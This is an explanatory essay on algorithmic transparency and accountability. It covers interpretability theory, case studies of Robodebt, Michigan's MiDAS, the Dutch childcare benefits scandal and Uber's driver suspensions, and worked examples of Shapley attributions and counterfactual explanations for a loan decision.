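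Lipton describes three levels at which a model can be transparent in this narrow sense. The whole model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time, as with the lender's formula. Its parts are transparent if each input and weight has a meaning that someone can put into words. Its training is transparent if researchers can prove how the learning procedure will behave, for example that it will always settle on the same solution. They can prove this for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, but not for modern deep learning.

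It follows that a simple type of model isn't always easy to read. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even when a model has few inputs, its weights can mislead. Lipton mentions that the association between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Some invented figures show how:

| | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
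|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Within each age group, vaccinated people have half the flu risk of unvaccinated people. But older people catch flu more often and are more likely to be vaccinated, so a model that leaves out age gives vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk. Someone who read that weight would see exactly how the model worked but could still wrongly conclude that vaccination increases the risk of flu.

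Explanations added afterwards include a sentence in ordinary language, a picture that highlights part of a scan, or a set of similar past cases. Lipton also includes the reasons people give for their own decisions. He asks how anyone could prove that such an explanation was correct and not "merely appeasing", and researchers have since tried to answer this with experiments.

Lipton thinks people ask for interpretable models when accuracy scores leave out something they care about. He describes a model that predicted who would die of pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the data, asthma patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have treated them less aggressively. A readable model would show the odd result for asthma, but a reader would also need to know how the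 patients in the data had been treated to understand it.

### Making the organisation visible

Social scientists usually start with that kind of knowledge. Their interest in transparency is older than machine learning and mostly concerns governments and companies. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) cites Albert Meijer's observation that economists value transparency for the sake of markets, political scientists for participation and legal scholars for lawful administration. Meijer defines transparency as information about an actor that allows others to monitor what the actor does. Under this definition, the bank is the actor and its model is one of its tools.

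Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, reviewed 242 English-language articles published between 2008 and 2018 and selected 93 as central. She organised them using Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Wieringa therefore looked for answers to five questions in the literature: who the actor is, who the forum is, how they are related, what the account must contain and what consequences can follow.

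Turunen's phone call failed on nearly all of these points. The employee did not represent anyone who could justify the refusal, and Turunen could not impose consequences. A different lender, Svea Ekonomi, faced a forum in 2018, when Finnish anti-discrimination authorities set a conditional fine for its discriminatory and opaque credit scoring.

Felzmann and colleagues also quote Wieringa's remark that seeing how a system works does not show "why this system was deemed 'good enough' at decision making". For example, someone who read every line of code in Colorado's benefits system would have found the incorrect rules but not learned how briefly the state had tested the system.

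Often several organisations would have to account for a system, because one company supplies the data, another builds the model, and an agency buys it for its staff to use. *Computer Says No* (2021) quotes Wieringa's term for their joint account, "a networked account", which covers every stage of a system's life. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, argues that explanations of single decisions leave out most of what such an account would cover. An agency can tell a claimant why the program refused her benefits without revealing where the data came from or what commercial interests the supplier had.

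The organisation also gives the model its authority. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people may defer to a system's output because the organisation has delegated a task to it and made rules about using it. A score of 55 means refusal only because the bank has told its staff that it does. Yasseri and colleagues add that explicitly sociological research on people and machines is still fairly limited and that much of the theory comes from neighbouring fields.

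Even a full view of the model and the organisation may change nothing. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known version of this argument in 2018. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarises their argument that the ideal of transparency equates seeing with knowing, depends on a system staying the same while people look at it, and leaves out the power that the system may have over those people. In Colorado, caseworkers could see that the computer was wrong but had no power to correct it.

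Johnson, an applied ethicist at the University of Virginia, goes further and argues that public discussion focuses too narrowly on algorithms and their opacity, because accountability is a social practice. This is a fair criticism of much technical research, but an organisation can't give a full account of a system it doesn't understand, such as the home-care algorithm in Arkansas.

### Why this outcome and not another?

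The computer scientist Tim Miller tried to bring the two fields together by asking what people want from an explanation. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He thought most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

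Miller's main finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. The invented lender's applicant has an income of €30,000 and three missed payments, which give her a score of 55 when she needs 60. If she asks why the bank refused her but approved a neighbour with the same income and two missed payments, the answer is that she missed a third payment. If she compares herself with a colleague who also missed three payments but earns €35,000, it is also true to answer that she earns €5,000 less. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on Miller's survey, points out that such questions are often easier to answer than a request for every cause, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases.

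The comparison also determines whether the answer lies in the model or in the organisation. Suppose the applicant applied last year with the same income and the same three missed payments, and an officer approved her. If she asks why the bank refused her this time, the answer is that it no longer lets officers overrule the score, and analysing the formula would not show that.

Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes, only one or two selected by the person explaining. This makes explanations manageable, but it lets the organisation choose which causes to mention. If the bank had raised its threshold from 55 to 60 the month before, the new threshold would explain the refusal just as well as her third missed payment does. A bank that mentioned only the missed payment would be giving a true explanation that hid its own part in the refusal.

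According to Miller, statistics tend to leave people unsatisfied unless someone also explains what causes the pattern. A lender using a learned model can say that past borrowers with one missed payment failed to repay twice as often as those with none. An applicant who missed her payments while she was in hospital may ask what that has to do with her. The model contains no causal explanation, so an employee would have to supply one and might guess.

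Finally, Miller treats explanation as part of a conversation, in which the person explaining considers what the listener already believes. The Osuuspankki employee's script was the same for every caller, so it could not reflect what each one believed.

### Information that people can act on

More recent work emphasises what people can do with an explanation. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that most AI explanations are hard for laypeople to understand, cover only the model's inner workings and give no way to change anything. They call transparency meaningful when it is technically possible to produce, connects with people's lives and supports action. They also use David Heald's older distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where somebody can understand and use it. An organisation can hide something by releasing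 so much data that nobody finds the important part.

One of their examples involves no disclosure by the organisation. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gave workers no way to share information about the people who posted the jobs. Turkopticon, a separate tool, let workers see how those people had treated other workers and helped them act together to get better work.

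*Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Audiences differ in what they can do, and so in what they need:

| Audience | What it needs to know | What would not help much |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | What made the difference in her case, which data the organisation used, and how to challenge the result | Source code, or the model's average accuracy |
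| Frontline worker | What the system leaves out, when it tends to be wrong, and whether staff may override it | A script to read to callers |
| Auditor | How the system responds to test cases, what data trained it, and what it decided in the past | A polished explanation of one decision |
| Regulator | Who answers for the system, what it is for, what auditors found, and whether the organisation fixed it | Code that the regulator has no staff to examine |
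| Public | That the system exists, why the organisation chose it, who supplied it, and whom its errors affect | Millions of unsorted records |

One person can belong to several of these audiences. The refused applicant needs to know about her missed payments, but as a voter she may care more about how often a public agency's system wrongly refuses people like her.

### Objections to full disclosure

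Publishing everything would be an obvious way to serve all these audiences. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) starts from that position and tests it against four objections: complex models remain hard to interpret after publication, as Burrell had argued, and disclosure would expose private data, damage companies' competitive position and help people game the system.

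De Laat explains gaming by comparing predictions with rankings. If a travel site reveals that cleanliness counts towards a hotel's ranking, owners will clean their rooms, which is what guests want. A predictive model, by contrast, uses indicators that are only correlated with what it predicts, and people can sometimes change the indicator alone. Lipton gives the example of credit scores that depend on how much of their credit limit people use. If someone who owes €3,000 persuades her bank to raise her limit from €6,000 to €10,000, the share she uses falls from 50% to 30%, but she is no more able to repay.

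This is a reason to withhold some details, but not all. A borrower who learns that missed payments count against her can improve her score by paying on time, which is good for the lender too. Like Vaassen's student, she needs this information to plan. The objection is stronger for systems that detect tax evasion or smuggling, where the people most interested in the indicators may be those trying to avoid triggering them.

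The privacy objection mainly concerns the data used to train a model. A lender that published its records of 2,000 past borrowers would expose their debts. Removing the names may not protect them, because nobody can be sure what a dataset will reveal once someone combines it with other data or analyses it in a new way. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this uncertainty "deep" opacity, and argues that avoiding it would require data scientists to stop using identifiable data.

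Companies also argue that rivals could copy a published model. Because the developer of COMPAS kept its method secret for this reason, the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had to rule on the tool's use without being able to verify how it worked. A public agency has no competitors for its benefits decisions, so when it refuses to publish a model on these grounds, it is usually protecting its supplier. The agency could require disclosure in the contract.

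De Laat concludes that, at least for the time being, only oversight bodies should have full access. He also wants organisations to prefer interpretable models, even if they lose some accuracy. Restricting access protects privacy and trade secrets fairly well, since auditors can examine data and code in confidence. It doesn't satisfy Lazar's demand that ordinary members of the community be able to judge how officials use their power, because the public would have to trust the auditors. However, the three objections about harm apply mostly to raw data, code and exact weights. An agency could publish a system's purpose, supplier and error rates, along with the auditors' findings, without revealing any of those.

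## What part did opacity play when automated systems went wrong?

In the best-documented failures, opacity prolonged mistakes and made them harder to contest, but it was rarely the original mistake. Official inquiries, courts and regulators have examined four cases closely. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system both applied short written rules to people who had claimed benefits. The Dutch tax authority combined a risk model with very strict repayment rules. Uber's software suspended drivers, and the company and its regulator still disagree about whether a person took part in some of the decisions.

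### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government used from about 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. The Department of Human Services obtained the income figures that employers had reported to the tax office, and a computer compared them with what each person had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply or could not explain the difference, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights under review and recalculated the benefit.

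Consider an invented claimant who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. She correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages out at

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

Suppose that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400, so the program calculates an overpayment of

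13 × A$400 = A$5,200.

A 10% penalty brings the demand to A$5,720, although she owes nothing. If her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the program would have spread her wages over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. Without those dates, averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. An expert who reported to the official inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, and that students are especially likely to have uneven incomes because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

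The inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, before Robodebt officials had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. They had also looked at the file and asked employers for information. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with details of earnings from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep.

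Many people did not know what they had to disprove. The automated letters did not explain the basis for the debt, according to *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, a University of Technology Sydney commentary. The claimant above could have spotted the mistake at once if the department had shown her the division by 26. The legal magazine LSJ reported that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016.

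The problem was visible early inside the department. The Robodebt Royal Commission found that if the results of a pilot held at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts. In January 2017, a benefits worker told a journalist that the computer was raising incorrect debts and that staff could not check its results against evidence people had already provided. Within months, critics had publicly exposed the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality. Yet the government waited until November 2019 to announce that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, according to a summary of the Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

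Officials concealed the scheme's legal weakness throughout. In March 2015 they gave ministers a proposal that did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed". When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services avoided handing over its own 2014 legal advice and represented the scheme as lawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the administrative appeals tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. The scheme continued anyway. An unpublished tribunal decision helps the person who won it, but later claimants may never hear of it. The Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security.

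In 2020, the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, and found that neither department had reviewed the scheme as a whole in response.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules to independent experts. It also proposed a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed on either the framework or the audit body.

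### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. A federal judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. The program looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits people had claimed, and sent a questionnaire to anyone it flagged. It then followed a set of if-then rules:

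- If the person did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, it recorded deliberate fraud.
- If the person replied but chose certain multiple-choice answers, it also recorded deliberate fraud, even if they had written that they did not mean to mislead anyone.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. When it made a finding of fraud, it sent notices for repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the person did not pay, the program had their tax refund intercepted, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

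Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and when she didn't answer, it found her guilty of fraud in May 2015. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo later admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. The agency had given her information, but in places where someone who had stopped claiming benefits had little reason to look.

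The questionnaire was also unhelpful. A consulting company, CSG, had advised the agency to make clear that the form concerned fraud and to state how much money was at stake. The agency's new form did neither, and unlike the old one, it didn't warn people that not responding would lead to a finding of fraud. Not all of CSG's advice favored claimants, since it also suggested removing some of the answers that led to innocent findings. But it did recommend that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions, and the agency chose to run many cases without an examiner.

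MiDAS also lacked some of the records it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation from 2017, describes a landscaping worker who had truthfully reported quitting his job. The program issued a fraud finding against him anyway. In April 2014, an administrative law judge threw out the finding and blamed a glitch in the new system. Another judge found that MiDAS could not read a claimant's faxed form because staff had scanned it into a separate archive. Judges could correct the cases that reached them, but the agency kept making automatic fraud findings until August 2015. In 2017, officials were still refusing to say why the system had gone wrong.

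The agency eventually reviewed every fraud finding from those years that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the number of cases and the percentages for each group, from which the other figures follow:

| Who handled the case | Cases | Share reversed | Cases reversed, roughly |
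|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Press reports often give an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that this figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they should not have had, but had not intended to commit fraud.

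The reversal rate may have been lower for investigators because they caught some of the computer's mistakes, but the computer may also have sent them different kinds of cases. Staff could use the same if-then rules as the program, so having a person involved did not guarantee a fresh judgement.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the reversals in this group by May 2017 involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter of the year. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost their job, would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks. Michigan's staff made the same mistake as Australia's computers did in Robodebt.

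Redress took much longer than the review. In 2017, the agency set out to refund $20.8 million. A separate class action for damages ended in January 2024, almost nine years after it began, when a court approved a $20 million settlement. About 3,000 people shared the settlement, although the agency's review had covered 49,910 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The number was smaller partly because a ruling limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

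The lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, knew about the accusation and protested on time. The agency had told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and it took his tax refund the following June despite his protest. It did not accept until September 2015 that he had been eligible for his benefits and had not misled anyone. This account comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), which allowed the plaintiffs to seek damages.

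Judges in Cahoo's case disagreed about how much the agency had to tell people. The district court thought the questionnaires were constitutionally inadequate because they did not specify what the person had supposedly done wrong. An appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, published by FindLaw. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and the court found no clearly established law that required more. It did not decide whether the forms had violated the Constitution.

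### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards childcare costs. This allowance is separate from Dutch child benefit, which starts automatically after a birth. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority's risk classification model scored applications for the allowance by how likely they were to be inaccurate.

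A high score alone did not determine what a family owed. According to NL Times (2020), from 2012 the authority regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the costs. It withdrew their allowance without giving reasons and reclaimed money it had already paid. It also treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the authority wrongly treated as deliberate frauds.

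An invented example helps to separate the model's effect from that of the rules. Suppose the authority checks 1,000 families and finds that 100 of them have each underpaid their own share by €200. Those families lose €1 million in total if it reclaims the full €10,000 allowance from each, but €20,000 if it reclaims only the shortfall. The model influences which families the authority checks, so a biased model can concentrate the losses on people with two nationalities. The repayment rule determines whether a family with a shortfall loses €200 or €10,000. Choosing families by lottery would have been fairer, but the repayment rule would still have ruined many of them.

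Opacity made it harder for parents to defend themselves. They couldn't send a missing document if they didn't know which one it was, or complain of discrimination if they didn't know their nationality had counted against them. But the people with power over the scheme were also at fault. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a role, Dutch News reported in *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned the following month.

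A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, examined decades of policy on fraud. According to BTW Media, it described political pressure for tougher enforcement, laws that left agencies little leeway, officials who treated signals as suspicion, and courts that upheld harsh results. Politicians had openly argued for the tougher approach, so secrecy can't explain why they adopted it. BTW Media also cautions that government claims of progress on compensation do not prove that every family has received full redress. In its annual report for 2023, the Dutch data protection authority warned that "very little has changed" in how government agencies use such algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

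### Uber

Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. In 2020, a French human rights association complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, CNIL, the case covers temporary suspensions of drivers for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no person took part in these decisions. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and a driver who loses access to the app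 can't earn money through it.

Uber rejects part of this account. According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that its policies include human review and allow drivers to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. These statements are compatible with some of the regulator's findings, because a company can have people review permanent deactivations while its software suspends drivers temporarily without human involvement. A driver may then lose several days' income before anyone looks at a dispute.

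The total number of drivers affected is unknown. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* noted that the regulator had not published a total. Uber argued that the fine was out of proportion and said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Reports also differ on when the incidents took place, with Reuters giving 2018 to 2022 and The Next Web giving 2020 to 2022.

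Uber said in August that it would appeal, but did not say when. Neither side had published the full decision at that point, so outsiders could not check who was right about permanent deactivations. Access logs or review records might settle the question, but Uber holds them. The fine does not compensate anyone. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped French drivers request their data, said it was preparing a class action to seek compensation.

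The same complaint had already led the Dutch authority to fine Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly. So opacity was one of the violations in this case, whereas in the other three it mainly worsened another wrong.

### Opacity or bad rules?

One way to separate the two is to imagine that everyone had known everything about each system, while the rules stayed the same.

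| Case | People affected | Time taken | Problem that would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 381,000 received refunds | Almost three years from heavy public criticism to the end of debts based solely on averaging | False debts that people had to disprove with old records |
| MiDAS | 49,910 in the agency's review | Sixteen months from an early ruling to the end of automatic fraud findings | Findings of fraud without evidence of intent |
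| Dutch childcare benefits | An estimated 26,000 | Eight years from 2012 to parliament's first report | Severe demands over small errors |
| Uber | No published total | Six years from complaint to fine | Lost income before anyone reviewed the case |

Bad law and policy caused most of the harm in the three government cases. Even if the agencies had kept their methods secret, most of the harm would not have occurred if Australia had used people's actual fortnightly earnings, Michigan had required evidence of intent, and the Netherlands had reclaimed only what parents owed.

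Robodebt is the clearest example of a simple system causing harm. Its central rule was simple division, and the Commission described the automation as a rigid set of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. MiDAS also used simple rules. Of Burrell's three sources of opacity, the complexity of models hardly mattered in either case. A better technique for explaining neural networks would not have helped, because officials could have explained both systems in a paragraph.

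Opacity still affected how many people suffered, and for how long. If Robodebt letters had shown the income averaging, some recipients who had not worked all year would have seen the error and challenged the debt instead of paying it. Officials also hid legal advice from the Ombudsman, which removed what the Commission called one of the best opportunities to end the scheme. At 20,000 notices a week, a month's delay in stopping it meant more than 80,000 further notices.

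Michigan's missing records caused errors more directly. The program, and any official who relied on it, lacked documents that would have disproved some accusations. The agency needed to know more about its own system before it could explain it to others, and even an exact explanation would have helped only claimants who still had copies of those documents and presented them in time.

Secrecy may not explain why these failures lasted so long. By early 2017, journalists, campaigners and staff had described Robodebt's main defects in public, and the scheme ran for almost three more years. Bauserman knew what the agency accused him of and still lost his tax refund. In both cases, as in Colorado, someone had useful information but no power to make the organisation act on it.

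The legal scholar Terry Carney similarly argues, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, that Australia's later reforms give individuals better protection but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures. The Commission's account of Robodebt's origins describes a strong drive for savings and intense pressure on public servants. Publishing the formula would not have removed that pressure, but it would have made it harder for officials to claim that nothing about how income was assessed had changed.

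### Failures without a comparison group

All four cases involve some opacity, but this does not show that opaque systems fail more often, because investigators rarely examine systems that work correctly.

Suppose a country has 1,000 automated systems, of which 900 are opaque and 100 are open to scrutiny, and 10% of each kind fail. Then 90 opaque systems and 10 open ones will fail. Someone who studied only the failures would find opacity in 90% of them, even though it made no difference to the failure rate.

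Opacity can also hide failures from investigators, which can make opaque systems look safer than they are. If 10% of 100 open systems and 10% of 900 opaque ones failed, there would be 10 failures in the first group and 90 in the second. If investigators found all 10 but only 30 of the 90, the apparent failure rates would be 10% and 3.3%, and the opaque systems would look three times as safe.

The four cases are better evidence of how failures unfold than of how common they are. Investigators obtained internal emails, legal advice and individual files, which show who knew what and when. To estimate how much transparency reduces errors, researchers would need to choose systems without knowing whether they had failed, then check a random sample of decisions from each against the original evidence and the law. Michigan's review came closest, since the agency re-examined all the unappealed fraud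 findings instead of waiting for complaints. But it covered a single system already known to have failed, and did not check people MiDAS had never accused.

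## Can an automated decision be explained in a way that helps the person affected?

Officials could have explained Robodebt or MiDAS in a paragraph, but a lender whose learned model has hundreds of inputs cannot do the same for an applicant. Researchers have developed three main approaches. The lender can use a model simple enough to read, calculate how much each input contributed to the score, or work out what would have led to a different result.

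Whether any of these helps depends on what the applicant wants to do. She may want to change her circumstances and apply again, which researchers call recourse. Or she may want the lender to withdraw its refusal. Contestability refers to whether she has the information to demand this. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the two aims rest on opposite assumptions. Advice about recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the lender wants to help. Someone who contests a decision suspects a mistake, and the lender may prefer that she doesn't find it.

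### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial tool in the *Loomis* case. A defendant can check in seconds whether the rules fit his record, and he can object to the use of his sex against him.

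Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's summary of Rudin's reasoning, which is that a model is no longer a black box if a separate explanation of it is always right, and that nobody can trust the explanation if it is sometimes wrong. The second claim is a little too strict, because an imperfect explanation can still help an engineer look for faults. But it is a fair warning for applicants, who cannot tell which explanations are wrong.

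Kayser-Bril adds that readable models are not necessarily less effective, and that lawmakers could require them wherever they perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that staff could apply in their heads. This explanation may be true for loans and benefits, but it is less convincing for photographs or free text, where nobody has found such a list that works.

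Even when a model can be interpreted, the person affected may not receive an explanation. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) cites research which found that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. Specialists can interpret these models, but banks use this ability mainly to improve the models, not to inform customers.

### Feature attribution

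A feature attribution divides a model's output among the inputs that produced it. One widely used method relies on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a loan, the inputs are the team, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score.

The invented lender's applicant earns €30,000, has three missed payments and scores 55, when she needs 60. Suppose that the average applicant earns €40,000 and has one missed payment. The average score is then 40 + 40 − 5 = 75, so she is 20 points below it. To divide up the 20 points, an analyst starts with the average applicant's values, replaces them with hers one at a time and notes how the score changes. The effect of a replacement can depend on which ones came before, so the method averages over every possible order. In symbols,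 the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. There are n inputs, of which |S| are in S. The model's score is v(S) when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have average values. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all the positive whole numbers below it, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*, and the second is the change in score from adding *i* to S.

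With only two inputs, each first bracket is ½. Replacing the average income takes the score from 75 to 65 if it happens first, and from 65 to 55 if it happens after the missed payments:

φ(income) = ½ × (65 − 75) + ½ × (55 − 65) = −10.

Missed payments also come to −10, and together they make up the 20 points.

The averaging matters when one input's effect on the score depends on another input. Suppose the lender subtracted another 6 points from anyone with both a below-average income and more than two missed payments. The applicant would score 49. Whichever input the analyst replaced first would lower her score by 10 points and the other would lower it by 16, so each input would get the average, −13. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 possible sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

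An attribution is easy to misread. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies the mistakes people make when they look to such an explanation for information it does not contain, such as what to change to get a better result. The applicant here needs only 5 more points in total to reach the pass mark of 60, but the attribution does not include the pass mark. It compares her with the average applicant, who passed by a wide margin, so she might conclude that she must make up 10 points on income.

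### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a decision by stating what would have had to be different for the result to change. A program searches for the smallest change to the application that would give the other result. The loan applicant, for example, would have reached 60 with an income of €35,000 or with two missed payments. Huang and Grote note that these explanations, called counterfactuals, are easy to produce, do not require examining the model's inner workings, and use a kind of reasoning that children develop between the ages of about five and twelve.

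However, what counts as "as close as possible" depends on how the program compares different kinds of change, such as €5,000 more income and one fewer missed payment. If it measures income in units of €10,000, the change in income is 0.5 and the change in missed payments is 1, so it will suggest a higher income. If it measures income in thousands of euros, the changes are 5 and 1, so it will suggest fewer missed payments. Programmers usually rescale the inputs to make them comparable, but they still have to choose how.

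For recourse, the applicant also needs a change she can make. She cannot undo a missed payment, although the lender may stop counting it after some years. She might raise her income by changing jobs, but many lenders also consider how long an applicant has held her job. Huang and Grote cite Karimi and colleagues, who recommend looking for the least demanding action that would change the result, taking its knock-on effects into account, and not just for the set of numbers closest to the applicant's current ones.

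### Several true explanations

An attribution also depends on the choice of whom to compare the applicant with. The table gives three comparisons, all correct for the same formula and the same score of 55. The average approved applicant in the second row is an added assumption.

| Compared with | Their score | Due to income | Due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (€40,000, one missed payment) | 75 | −10 | −10 |
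| The average approved applicant (€50,000, one missed payment) | 85 | −20 | −10 |
| An approved applicant with the same income (€30,000, two missed payments) | 60 | 0 | −5 |

An applicant could learn that the two inputs mattered equally, that income mattered twice as much, or that income did not matter at all. With a complex model, the choice of explanation method adds further differences. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on artificial data and found that none performed best in all conditions. It warns that organisations that choose a method by reputation risk giving plausible but inaccurate explanations. Testing does not fully settle which method to use, because researchers have several criteria for whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and these can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines these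 conflicts.

A lender or other organisation can take advantage of this by picking, from many true explanations, the ones that suit it. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Suppose a man would have got a job interview with another year's experience, and would also have got one if he were white. An employer that mentions only the experience tells him something true and useful for his next application, but withholds the fact that would let him contest this rejection.

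### An error in the record

Now suppose that the loan applicant missed only two payments and someone entered a third by mistake. Her score should have been 60, and the lender should have approved her. The attribution still gives −10 for income and −10 for missed payments, because it correctly describes how the model treated a false record. With the right data, the figure for missed payments would have been −5, but she has no reason to expect that.

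| What the lender gives her | Can she find the mistake? |
|---|---|
| Income −10, missed payments −10 | No |
| "You would have passed with an income of €35,000" | No |
| "You would have passed with two missed payments" | Yes, if she knows she missed only two |
| The full formula, without her data | Only if she works out her own score |
| Her data: €30,000 and three missed payments | Yes, if she knows she missed only two |

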